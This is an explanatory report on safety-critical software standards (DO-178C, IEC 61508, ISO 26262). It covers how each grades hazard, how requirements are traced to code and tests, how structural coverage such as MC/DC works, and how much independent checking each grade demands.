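# Traceability, Independence and Change Impact in DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and Their Use for AI Security

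## The three standards and how they grade danger

DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are standards for building computer-based systems whose failure can injure or kill people. DO-178C covers software in aircraft, IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262 covers the electronics and software of road vehicles. Engineers who follow them produce records that let a regulator, a customer or an outside assessor judge whether the system is safe enough to use.

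In all three standards, a team grades how dangerous a failure could be, and the grade determines how much checking the team must do and record. All three also require traceability, independence and change impact analysis. Traceability means recording links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Independence means that someone other than the person who made an item checks it. Change impact analysis means working out which earlier results a change has invalidated. Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they show that a model is secure and then retrain it, so these standards are an obvious place to look for methods.

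### What each standard covers and what force it has

RTCA, a US non-profit that develops aviation standards, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent document as ED-12C. Neither is law. Aircraft makers must satisfy airworthiness regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces in the United States. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), usually cited as Advisory Circular 20-115D, describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. The circular is not mandatory either, and a company may use another method if it persuades the FAA that the method satisfies the regulations, but a company that chooses to use the circular must follow it in all applicable respects.

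IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) standard for functional safety, which IEC (2022) defines as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a switch and controller that stop an industrial robot when someone opens the gate provide functional safety, but the fence around the robot does not, even though it also makes the robot safer. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the standard is meant both to help committees write standards for particular industries and to apply directly where an industry has none. Machinery, process plants and nuclear power all have their own versions. IEC 61508 is not a harmonised standard under any EU directive, so following it does not earn a product a legal presumption of conformity. Companies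 follow it mostly because contracts require it or customers want a certificate. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, notes that third parties such as the German TÜV inspection companies often assess components.

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle adaptation of IEC 61508. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), it applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds, and addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in those systems. It does not address their nominal performance, so a camera that works as designed but still misses a pedestrian falls outside its scope. ISO 21448 covers that case. ISO 26262 is voluntary, but carmakers make it binding on suppliers by writing it into their contracts.

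All three standards deal mainly with accidents rather than attacks. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 has no binding requirements on malicious action outside the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers readers to separate security standards. AI security practitioners can use the standards' rigorous approach to evidence, but they need another source for their account of the attacker.

### Which editions are current

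The edition of DO-178C that the FAA recognises dates from 13 December 2011.

The second edition of IEC 61508, published on 30 April 2010, is still the one to use. IEC registered the final text of the third edition's software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. Two days later, the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still listed the general part as in development, with no record of publication. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft is already designated IEC 61508-1:2026, so a reference to a 2026 edition does not prove that the edition is out. According to IEC's summary of the changes, the new software part adds requirements on regression testing (running earlier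 tests again after a change) and gathers the traceability requirements into a single table. The new general part adds requirements on independence and clarifies how AI fits the scope.

ISO 26262 is further from a new edition. The second edition, published in 2018, is in force, and sources disagree about the progress of the third. The *Automotive Standards Update* from Omnex, a consultancy that trains automotive suppliers, puts the second draft in the last quarter of 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. ISO's records, however, show that a second working draft already exists. Its *Road vehicles* page for Part 7 lists document WD 26262-7.2, whose comment period had ended by June 2026, and the comment period for the corresponding draft of Part 9 closed on 3 March. Omnex may be counting drafts differently, but ISO is the better source for the current stage. Its records show that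 the third edition is a working draft, with the formal public draft and the final votes still to come. ISO's page gives no publication date, so the 2028 date is only Omnex's forecast.

### The vocabulary of checking

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or must never do, precise enough for someone to check. For example, "The controller shall reduce brake pressure within 50 milliseconds of detecting a locked wheel" is a requirement, but "The brakes shall be safe" is too vague to check.

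Verification means checking whether a product meets its requirements. It includes testing, reviews, in which people read a document or code against a checklist, and analyses, such as calculating the longest time a program can take to respond. Validation means checking whether the requirements were right for the system's real use. Suppose a brake controller is required to react within 50 milliseconds and always does, but on ice the car needs a reaction within 20 to avoid sliding. The controller passes verification even though its requirement fails validation.

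Evidence is any recorded result offered to show that a requirement is met. An assessor cannot give credit for a test that an engineer ran but never recorded. A baseline is an identified, frozen version of the product together with its records. Test results belong to the baseline on which the team obtained them, and someone has to determine whether they still hold for the next version.

### Aircraft software: levels A to E

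Aviation grades software by the worst effect a fault in it could have on the aircraft. Safety engineers list each function's failure conditions, meaning the effects on the aircraft and the people in it, and classify each by severity. According to the FAA, the system safety process, which is separate from software development, then uses these classifications to assign the function a minimum level. The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the software team must satisfy.

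| Level | Worst failure condition | Typical effect | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 69 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, which the crew can easily handle | 26 |
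| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

Moving from level D to level C more than doubles the number of objectives, while moving from B to A adds only two, though more of the objectives at level A require an independent checker.

The design of the aircraft can change the software level. If an independent backup means that no single software fault can bring the aircraft down, the safety engineers may be able to assign a lower level to either the main system or the backup.

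A DO-178C software level, such as Level A, describes how carefully a team worked and what evidence it can show, not how often the software will fail. Aviation regulators set numerical targets for whole systems, such as about one occurrence per billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure condition. DO-178C assigns no probability to software bugs, because software does not wear out. A bug is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive.

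### Safety systems in general: SIL 1 to 4

IEC 61508 starts by comparing how often a dangerous event would happen without protection with the lower frequency that society or the plant's owner will tolerate. Protective functions must reduce the first frequency to the second, and the safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how much of that reduction a particular electronic function must provide.

If a chemical reactor would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable frequency is once in 50,000 years, the plant needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten provides a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 500 for the electronic shutdown system. The shutdown system may therefore fail no more than once in every 500 times the plant needs it, a probability of 0.002, which corresponds to SIL 2. Without the valve, the shutdown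 system has to provide the whole factor of 5,000, which corresponds to SIL 3, although the explosion would be just as bad. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, describes the same arrangement from an early draft of the standard, with mechanical devices and electronic systems together providing the required reduction.

| SIL | Risk reduction factor | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
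|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The arithmetic depends on judgments about how often the reactor would burst and what is tolerable. The standard does not prescribe one procedure for making them. According to IEC's summary, Part 5 illustrates both quantitative and qualitative methods, and the choice depends on the sector and the circumstances. Two competent teams can therefore arrive at different SILs for the same plant.

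The numbers also fit hardware much better than software. Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a relay or sensor will fail. For software, the SIL works more like an aviation level and sets how rigorous the development must be. IEC 61508 has a separate term, systematic capability, for confidence based on rigorous development. The third edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability a component has achieved.

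### Road vehicles: ASIL A to D

ISO 26262 grades a hazardous event, which is a malfunction combined with a driving situation. The analysts give the event three ratings:

- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often a vehicle is in the situation. E4 usually means more than 10% of operating time, and E3 between 1% and 10%.
- Controllability, from C0 to C3, for how well the driver or others at risk can avoid the harm. C2 means that at least 90% of them would manage it, and C3 that fewer would.

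A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Leaving aside the zero ratings, adding the digits gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower receives the label QM, for quality management, which means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough. For the highest severity, S3, the table reads:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
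|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

One standard hazard is a car braking with full force on a motorway when nobody has asked it to. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, includes potential unintended deceleration among the hazards it analyses. The event can defensibly be rated S3 for severity, because a following car or lorry may hit the braking car at high speed and kill someone. Exposure is E4, because many cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time on fast roads. Controllability is C3, because the driver cannot release brakes that the computer is holding on, and the driver behind has a second or two to react. The ratings add up to 10, which makes the event ASIL D.

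An analyst could object that exposure should count only the time when another vehicle is close behind, not all motorway driving, because the harm requires that vehicle. If that is only 5% of operating time, exposure falls to E3 and the grade to ASIL C. Another analyst might argue that most following drivers would brake or swerve in time, which makes controllability C2 and also lowers the grade by one. Both arguments are plausible, but the team may not lower the rating by citing the monitoring software inside its own braking system. The analysis assumes that the system's internal safety mechanisms are absent, because the grade is used to determine how good they must be.

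The team then writes a safety goal, for example that the vehicle shall not brake without a valid request. The goal takes the highest ASIL of the events it covers, and more detailed requirements inherit that grade. Becker and colleagues ended up with eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements for one braking system.

### Why the scales do not convert

No official conversion exists between the three scales, although engineers often place ASIL D near SIL 3. The letters run in opposite directions (A is the strictest software level and the mildest ASIL), but the bigger obstacle is that each standard grades danger differently. The software level depends on severity and the aircraft's design. The SIL depends on the gap between the unprotected risk and a tolerable one. The ASIL takes into account how often the car is in a dangerous situation, but not how often the component fails.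 Its top severity class covers fatal injury however many people die, while a chemical plant's owner may set a much stricter target for an accident that could kill a whole neighbourhood.

Even within aviation, moving between scales requires an explicit ruling. An older edition of the standard, DO-178A, had levels 1 to 3, and the FAA had to publish a table showing where software at those levels remains acceptable. Software at the old Level 2 can be used where a project now needs Level B, C or D, but not A. Nobody has published an equivalent ruling for using a SIL 3 component in an aircraft.

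The standards also differ in what a grade requires. Under DO-178C, a team must meet every objective that applies at its level, but has some freedom in how to meet each one. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 rely heavily on tables that recommend particular techniques more or less strongly depending on the grade, and a team that leaves out a strongly recommended technique has to justify the substitute. Omron, reproducing IEC's guidance, says the SIL is one of the factors that affect how rigorously a team must satisfy a requirement.

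The grade comes from an assessment that precedes most of the software work, so an error in that assessment can lead to the wrong amount of evidence. If the analysts rate a catastrophic failure condition as only major, the software team will correctly produce evidence for 62 objectives when the function needed 71.

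## What the texts require: linking requirements to code and tests

The software level determines how much evidence a team needs. Under DO-178C, the team should arrange most of that evidence along a chain from what the aircraft system must do, through increasingly detailed requirements, to the code. The chain also links each requirement to its tests and their results. An airliner's wheel brakes are a convenient example, because brakes that are already on at touchdown can burst the tyres.

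### The chain in DO-178C

A system requirement describes the brake system as a whole, for example that it shall not brake the wheels while the aircraft is in the air. System engineers allocate part of this requirement to software. The software team then writes high-level requirements, which describe the software's behaviour as seen from outside. One might be that the software shall command brake pressure only when the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot is pressing the pedals or the autobrake is requesting braking. (The autobrake slows the aircraft automatically after landing.) Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. For instance, the software shall treat the aircraft as on the ground only when the sensors on both main landing gears report weight.

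The programmer writes source code to meet the low-level requirements, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the processor runs. A tester writes test cases for each requirement, which consist of inputs and the required result. A test procedure gives the steps for running those cases on the test equipment, and the test result records what the software did.

DO-178C calls the record of the links between these items "trace data". The *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023), from a certification consultancy, lists six links that the reviewer must be able to follow in both directions.

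| Link | Software levels |
|---|---|
| System requirement and high-level requirement | A, B, C, D |
| High-level and low-level requirement | A, B, C |
| Low-level requirement and source code | A, B, C |
| Software requirement and test case | A, B, C, D (at D, high-level requirements only) |
| Test case and test procedure | A, B, C, D |
| Test procedure and test result | A, B, C, D |

Level D software needs the links between test cases, procedures and results because it must still pass tests against the high-level requirements. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a reconstruction of the reasoning behind DO-178C, includes trace data in the evidence for those tests at Level D.

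DO-178C does not require Level D teams to submit low-level requirements or source code as evidence, though the previous edition, DO-178B, did. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the change makes it easier to use bought-in software whose vendor keeps the design private. It also left an inconsistency, because Level D teams must still be able to regenerate their software from the archive, which is hard without the source code.

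The six links do not include object code, but Level A has a separate objective for it. A compiler can insert instructions that correspond to nothing in the source code, such as a check that an index stays within a table. A Level A team must look for such additions and verify them. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska, 2015) describes a tool developed for an Airbus control system that traces source code to object code. Certification authorities accepted the resulting workflow for Level A.

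In practice, the links between requirements seldom form a tree, because one high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, and one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. George Romanski, chief executive of the verification company Verocel and a member of the committee behind DO-178C, described this problem in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014). Auditors kept asking Verocel to explain such relationships, so the company began to attach a written explanation to every link that was not obvious, and to review the explanations as carefully as the requirements.

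A link records only that somebody believes two items belong together. A high-level requirement can be linked to the right system requirement and still specify the wrong behaviour. DO-178C therefore has separate objectives for tracing high-level requirements to system requirements and for complying with them, and a reviewer has to check both.

### What each direction catches

Following the links downward exposes requirements that nobody implemented or tested. If the ban on braking in the air has no high-level requirement beneath it, the programmers may not know about it. If it has requirements and code but no test case, nobody has shown that the code enforces it.

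Following the links upward from code to requirements exposes code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer adds a routine that pulses the brakes at power-up to check the valves, because it is useful on the test bench. The software could still pass every planned test, since no requirement mentions the pulse and no test looks for it. But a reviewer who looks for the routine's requirement will find none.

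Upward links also help with diagnosis. NASA points out in its software guidance that a test engineer can trace back from a failed test to find out whether an incomplete or unclear requirement caused the defect.

According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178B already expected links in both directions but did not make this clear. DO-178C states the expectation explicitly and makes trace data a separate item that the team must produce. The FAA expected little change in its own reviews because its engineers had always checked both directions.

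### Derived requirements

Some requirements legitimately have no parent. Suppose the weight sensors' readings flicker as the wheels bounce on landing, so a designer requires the software to wait until both sensors have reported weight continuously for 200 milliseconds. No system requirement specifies a delay. In DO-178C, the designer's requirement is a derived requirement, which either does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement or specifies behaviour beyond it. The team must record why the requirement exists and test it like any other.

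The team must also send the derived requirement to the system engineers, including those who carry out the safety assessment. Those engineers analysed a brake system without the extra 200-millisecond delay. The delay may be harmless on a long dry runway, but on a short wet one a bouncing aircraft could restart the timer several times and run out of runway. A programmer cannot judge this risk from the software alone. The FAA tells its engineers to look for explicit feedback from the system side on derived requirements, so proof that the software team sent a document is not enough.

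The handover matters because DO-178C contains no safety analysis. Holloway and Graydon found that its logic relies on a separate safety process having produced the right system requirements. When a software decision adds behaviour that those requirements do not cover, someone must report that behaviour to the safety engineers. This duty applies to derived high-level requirements even at Level D.

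If a team leaves a design decision out of the requirements, the trace data and the list of tests still look complete, because both start from the requirements the team wrote down.

### Dead, deactivated and extraneous code

Extraneous code is code that traces to no system or software requirement. Dead code is extraneous code that a development error left in the program and that cannot run in any operational configuration, such as a branch behind a condition that can never be true. The brake pulse at power-up is extraneous but not dead, because it runs every time.

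The normal remedy for extraneous code is to remove it. Pothon describes one exception, in which the team may leave it in the source code if they show that it does not reach the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of future releases.

Deactivated code is in the program on purpose and traces to requirements. For example, an aircraft maker might install the same braking software on two models and switch off the autobrake functions on the model that has no autobrake. The team must explain in its plans how it will prevent accidental activation, design a mechanism to prevent it, and develop the deactivated code itself to DO-178C. The FAA notes that under the previous edition, some developers had considered only the deactivation mechanism and not the deactivated code. According to Pothon, if code should never run in any configuration, such as the unused part of a reused component,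 the team may be able to develop it at a lower software level or verify it less thoroughly.

A reviewer may therefore have to treat identical branches in two programs differently, even though neither branch ever runs, because one has a requirement and a documented reason for being off while the other is a mistake.

### Structural coverage

Trace links usually point to whole functions, so a function can trace to a valid requirement and still contain a few lines unrelated to it. To find such lines, the team measures structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code run during the requirements-based tests.

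Requirements-based tests alone can miss part of the code because programmers can meet one requirement in different ways. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for DO-178B, gives the example of software that must detect a red traffic light. One programmer checks whether the red lamp is on, while another checks that neither green nor yellow is on. Both checks give the same answer as long as exactly one lamp is lit. A tester working only from the requirement does not know which check the program uses.

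When some code has not run, the team has to find out why:

- If the tests were too thin, the team adds test cases for the existing requirements.
- If a requirement was missing or vague, the team corrects it and then tests it.
- If the code is extraneous, the team removes it.
- If the code is deactivated, the team shows that it cannot start by accident, or tests it in the configuration that uses it.

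The team may not write a test from the code just to make the untested lines run. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that people who work from the code tend to take its actual output as the expected result, so the test can pass even when the code is wrong. Such a test also cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, because there is no code to start from. Romanski makes the same objection to tools that generate tests from the code.

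DO-178C uses three coverage measures of increasing strictness. Statement coverage, which applies at Levels A, B and C, means every statement in the program has run at least once. This is easy to satisfy, and it can miss simple errors. Hayhurst and colleagues show a short program in which a single set of inputs runs every statement and gives the same result even if the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line.

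Decision coverage applies at Levels A and B. It requires that every decision come out both true and false during testing. A decision is a complete true-or-false expression, such as the one that determines whether to command brake pressure.

Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a true-or-false part of a decision. The tests must exercise each condition as both true and false, and show that it can change the decision's outcome by itself.

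The braking requirement has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means that the aircraft is on the ground, B that the pilot is pressing the pedals and C that the autobrake is requesting braking. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: on the ground | B: pedals pressed | C: autobrake request | Command brake pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
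| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage, but they don't exercise the autobrake.

These four tests can still miss a dangerous error. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", the software will brake whenever the autobrake requests it, even in the air. This faulty code passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. Replacing test 2 with one in which the aircraft is in the air, the pedals are free and the autobrake is requesting braking would expose the error, because the faulty software would brake when it should not. The new set would still meet MC/DC, because the new test differs from test 4 only in A.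 A team can therefore reach 100% MC/DC with tests that miss an error another set would catch.

Trying every combination would remove that element of luck, but it would require eight tests here, and the number doubles with each additional input. A decision with 36 inputs has nearly 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to run at 100 tests a second, whereas MC/DC generally needs a minimum of 37 tests. Decisions of that size are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that five pieces of Level A airborne equipment contained 20,256 logical expressions. About 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage, but two had 36 or more.

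The definition is hard to apply when a condition appears twice. The braking decision could also take the form "(A and B) or (A and C)". DO-178C counts the two appearances of A as separate conditions, but a tester cannot change one while holding the other fixed. DO-178C now explicitly accepts masking MC/DC, a variant that solves this problem. If B is true and C is false, the second bracket is false whatever A is, so any change in the outcome must come from the first A. Pothon remarks that people discuss the exact meaning of MC/DC more than how it helps to detect errors.

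At Levels A to C, the tests must also exercise the connections between components. Data coupling means one component depends on data from another, and control coupling means one component influences whether or how another runs. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) advises that the two need different analyses and that a team must do both. Some tools extract a function from the program and test it in isolation. Romanski considers this adequate for testing the function itself but not its connections. Verocel tests each function inside the complete program that will fly.

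### A trace table with a gap

A team can keep its links in a matrix. In a layout that NASA recommends, the team fills in the columns from left to right as work proceeds, and readers trace links upward by reading from right to left. The braking requirement, here numbered HLR-7, traces to the system requirement not to brake in the air. Part of the matrix for HLR-7 might look like this:

| High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Source code | Test case | Procedure | Result |
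|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLR-7 | LLR-21: treat the aircraft as on the ground only when both gear sensors report weight | ground_state | TC-41 | TP-12 | Pass |
| HLR-7 | LLR-22: if the signal from either sensor is lost, treat the aircraft as in the air | ground_state | **missing** | – | – |
| HLR-7 | LLR-23: command pressure only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pedals or autobrake request it | brake_command | TC-43 | TP-13 | Pass |

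LLR-22 has code but no test case. An auditor would conclude that the team has no test evidence that the software responds correctly to a lost signal and that, at Levels A, B and C, it has not met the objective of covering its low-level requirements with tests. The auditor could not conclude from the missing test that the code is wrong.

Under the official clarification of DO-178B that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement to which it traces. Nobody has done so for LLR-22, so a coverage report would not be enough even if it showed every statement in ground_state as executed. TC-41 may have run the relevant lines, since the same code could handle a sensor that reports no weight and a sensor that reports nothing at all.

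The auditor would next ask whether a suitable test exists outside the matrix. If one does, the team can add the link, provided that the test's expected result comes from LLR-22 and the test ran on the current baseline. Otherwise the team has to write and run one. Either way, the auditor has reason to examine more rows, because the team's own review should have caught the empty cell.

At Level D the same gap would not be a finding, since the team does not have to submit low-level requirements. The team would still need tests for HLR-7, but HLR-7 does not mention lost signals, so those tests might never include one. DO-178C requires robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs, but the FAA notes that these too must come from requirements. If the requirements do not specify the right response to a lost signal, the team has to add that response to them before it can test the software's behavior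 properly.

### IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508 treats forward and backward traceability as separate techniques. Forward traceability checks that a later document covers everything in an earlier one, for example that the software safety requirements address every relevant system safety requirement. Backward traceability checks that everything in the later document is justified by something in the earlier one.

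The 2010 edition of Part 3, the software part, lists these techniques in separate tables for each phase of development. They cover the steps from system safety requirements to software safety requirements and on to the architecture, design, tests and validation plan, with backward links for several of the steps. The tables recommend them at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommend them at SIL 3 and 4. A SIL 2 team therefore has more room to justify an incomplete trace than a DO-178C team at Level C, for which the links are part of the required evidence. The third edition replaces the scattered entries with a single table on management activities that continue throughout the software's life. According to IEC, the new edition of Part 2, which covers hardware and complete electronic systems, also clarifies its traceability requirements.

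IEC 61508 treats compilers differently. Part 3 sets requirements for support tools, including language translators (IEC, 2010), so a team builds confidence in the compiler itself as well as examining its output.

ISO 26262's general rules are in Part 8 and apply to both hardware and software. Each safety requirement needs a unique identifier, a status and an ASIL. It also needs references to its source at the level above, to the lower-level requirements or the part of the design that carries it out, and to its verification specification. Part 6 applies the same principle to software, where links between the software safety requirements and the software architecture should run in both directions.

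The word "derived" can confuse engineers who move between aviation and cars because it has different meanings in the two fields' standards. In ISO 26262, a derived safety requirement is one that the team has developed from a higher-level requirement, its parent. In DO-178C, a requirement is usually derived because it has no direct parent.

All three standards use structural coverage, but they link it to their grades differently. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 refer to branch coverage, which is close to decision coverage.

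| Measure | DO-178C | IEC 61508-3 (2010) | ISO 26262-6 (2018), for software units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Required at A, B and C | Recommended at SIL 1, highly recommended at SIL 2 to 4 | Highly recommended at ASIL A and B, recommended at C and D |
| Decision or branch | Required at A and B | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Recommended at ASIL A, highly recommended at B to D |
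| MC/DC | Required at A | Recommended at SIL 1 to 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 | Recommended at ASIL A to C, highly recommended at D |

The ISO 26262 entry for statement coverage appears weaker at the stricter grades because those grades call for branch coverage, and tests that take every branch will normally run every statement too. Both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow less than 100% coverage if the team explains why the remaining code is untested. For example, ordinary tests may be unable to trigger defensive code that responds to a hardware fault.

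## What the texts require: who may check whose work

A trace matrix can be complete even when the code and its test share one person's misreading of a requirement. Under LLR-22, the brake requirement in the matrix above, the software must treat the aircraft as in the air if it loses the signal from either weight sensor. A programmer who misreads "either" as "both" will write code that reacts only when it loses both signals. If the same programmer writes the test, it will cut both signals and the code will pass. A second person working from the requirement might cut only one signal and expose the error.

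All three standards require more separation between the people who do the work and the people who check it as the danger grows. DO-178C lists the individual checks that someone else must do. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 concentrate on the people who judge the safety work as a whole, and on how independent they must be of the people who did it.

### What DO-178C means by independence

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. In verification, a tool may replace the human checker if its check is equivalent. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to make the team correct the problems they find.

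The rule applies item by item, so two programmers may check each other's code. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from a verification tool vendor, summarises the official discussion paper on the subject. The checker does not have to work for another company or report to another manager. The person who writes the source code cannot write the tests for the low-level requirements behind it, but may write the tests for the high-level requirements, because more people usually take part in developing those requirements.

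The rule is stricter for parameter data, which are configuration tables the team can change without changing the program, such as brake pressure limits for each aircraft model. According to LDRA, someone other than the table's author must verify the table, and another independent reviewer must confirm that the verification was done properly.

Quality assurance staff check whether the team followed its own plans and standards, but they do not have to repeat the tests. Before release, the team holds a conformity review, which includes checking that it can rebuild the software from the archived source code. Pothon notes that the standard only requires quality assurance staff to obtain assurance that this review took place, although many people believe they must conduct it themselves.

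### How many objectives need an independent checker

Only some of DO-178C's objectives require independence.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objectives | 71 | 69 | 62 | 26 |
| Verification objectives with independence | 25 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality assurance objectives with independence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total with independence | 30 | 18 | 5 | 2 |

Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, publishes totals that are three higher at every level (33, 21, 8 and 5) without explaining how it counted. Its totals probably include DO-178C's three objectives for certification liaison, the team's dealings with the authority, which are the same from Level D to Level A. But the tables that LDRA lists as containing independence requirements cover verification and quality assurance, not certification liaison, so 30, 18, 5 and 2 are the better figures.

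At Levels C and D, a programmer may verify their own code. Quality assurance checks that the team followed its plans, but no objective requires a second engineer to check whether the code is correct.

### What Levels B and A add

Level B adds seven objectives to those of Level C. According to Holloway and Graydon, three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three concern whether people can verify the requirements, design and code, and one concerns decision coverage.

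Level B also introduces independent verification. Someone other than the developer must check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and use accurate algorithms. The low-level requirements need the same three checks, with compliance judged against the high-level requirements. The source code and the executable code must also be independently checked for compliance with the low-level requirements. Two more objectives cover parameter data, and the last three require independent confirmation of the coverage measurements for statements, decisions and the coupling between components.

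Level A adds two objectives to those of Level B, MC/DC and the verification of code that the compiler has inserted, and requires independence for both. It also requires independence for ten objectives that a Level B team may meet without it. Three of these concern the software's architecture, including the barriers that stop one component from corrupting another. Two concern the source code, and one concerns tests with abnormal inputs. The other four concern whether the test procedures are correct, whether someone has explained any unexpected results, whether the tests cover the high-level requirements, and whether they cover the low-level requirements.

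Holloway and Graydon conclude that every difference between Levels B and A is a matter of confidence. Developers of Level A software need better grounds for saying that it is correct, but the software does not have to be correct in any additional sense.

The standard barely explains why particular objectives need independence at particular levels. Holloway and Graydon report that the DO-178C committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on why each objective applies at one level and not another. The figures of 18 and 30 come from what experienced engineers could agree on, not from measurements of how many errors independent checkers find.

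### IEC 61508: person, department, organisation

IEC 61508 sets levels of independence for the functional safety assessment, in which assessors investigate the work and judge whether the system achieves the safety it needs. In the 2010 edition, the required level depends on the safety integrity level (SIL) when they assess the design of the electronic system and its software. It depends on the worst consequence of a failure when they assess work on the installation as a whole, such as the hazard analysis.

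| SIL, for the electronic system and software | Consequence, for the installation as a whole | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | Person |
| 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Person or department |
| 3 | Several deaths | Department or organisation |
| 4 | Very many deaths | Organisation |

The two scales can require different levels of independence for the same plant. The chemical reactor described earlier needed only a SIL 2 shutdown system because a relief valve provided part of the protection, so an independent person might be enough to assess its design. But if an explosion could kill several people, the assessor of the hazard analysis must come from at least an independent department.

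Where the table offers two options, the stricter one is more appropriate if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or uses new technology. An independent person must have taken no part in the work being assessed and have no direct responsibility for it. An independent organisation must have separate management and other resources. A large group may have an internal safety organisation that qualifies, while a small firm may have to hire an outsider even to find an independent person.

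These levels of independence do not cover everyday verification. The 2010 edition leaves the independence of testers and reviewers to the standards for each industry, or to a judgment based on factors such as the project's size and complexity. The third edition may set requirements for some of this work. IEC says in its summary of the changes that Annex B introduces requirements on levels of independence for "functional safety assurance activities", a broader phrase than functional safety assessment. The summary does not list those activities or indicate whether the levels themselves have changed.

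### ISO 26262: confirmation measures and degrees I0 to I3

ISO 26262 has three kinds of independent check, which it calls confirmation measures. In a confirmation review, a reviewer checks whether an important document, such as the safety plan, provides convincing evidence of safety. In a functional safety audit, an auditor checks whether the team carried out the processes that the standard requires. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the finished system achieves functional safety and recommends accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it.

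The standard attaches a degree of independence to each measure:

- I0: the company should carry out the measure, and if it does, the checker must not be the author.
- I1: the company must carry out the measure, and the checker must not be the author.
- I2: the checker must also come from outside the author's team, which means reporting to a different direct superior.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

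The 2018 edition assigns them as follows. The safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

| Confirmation measure | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

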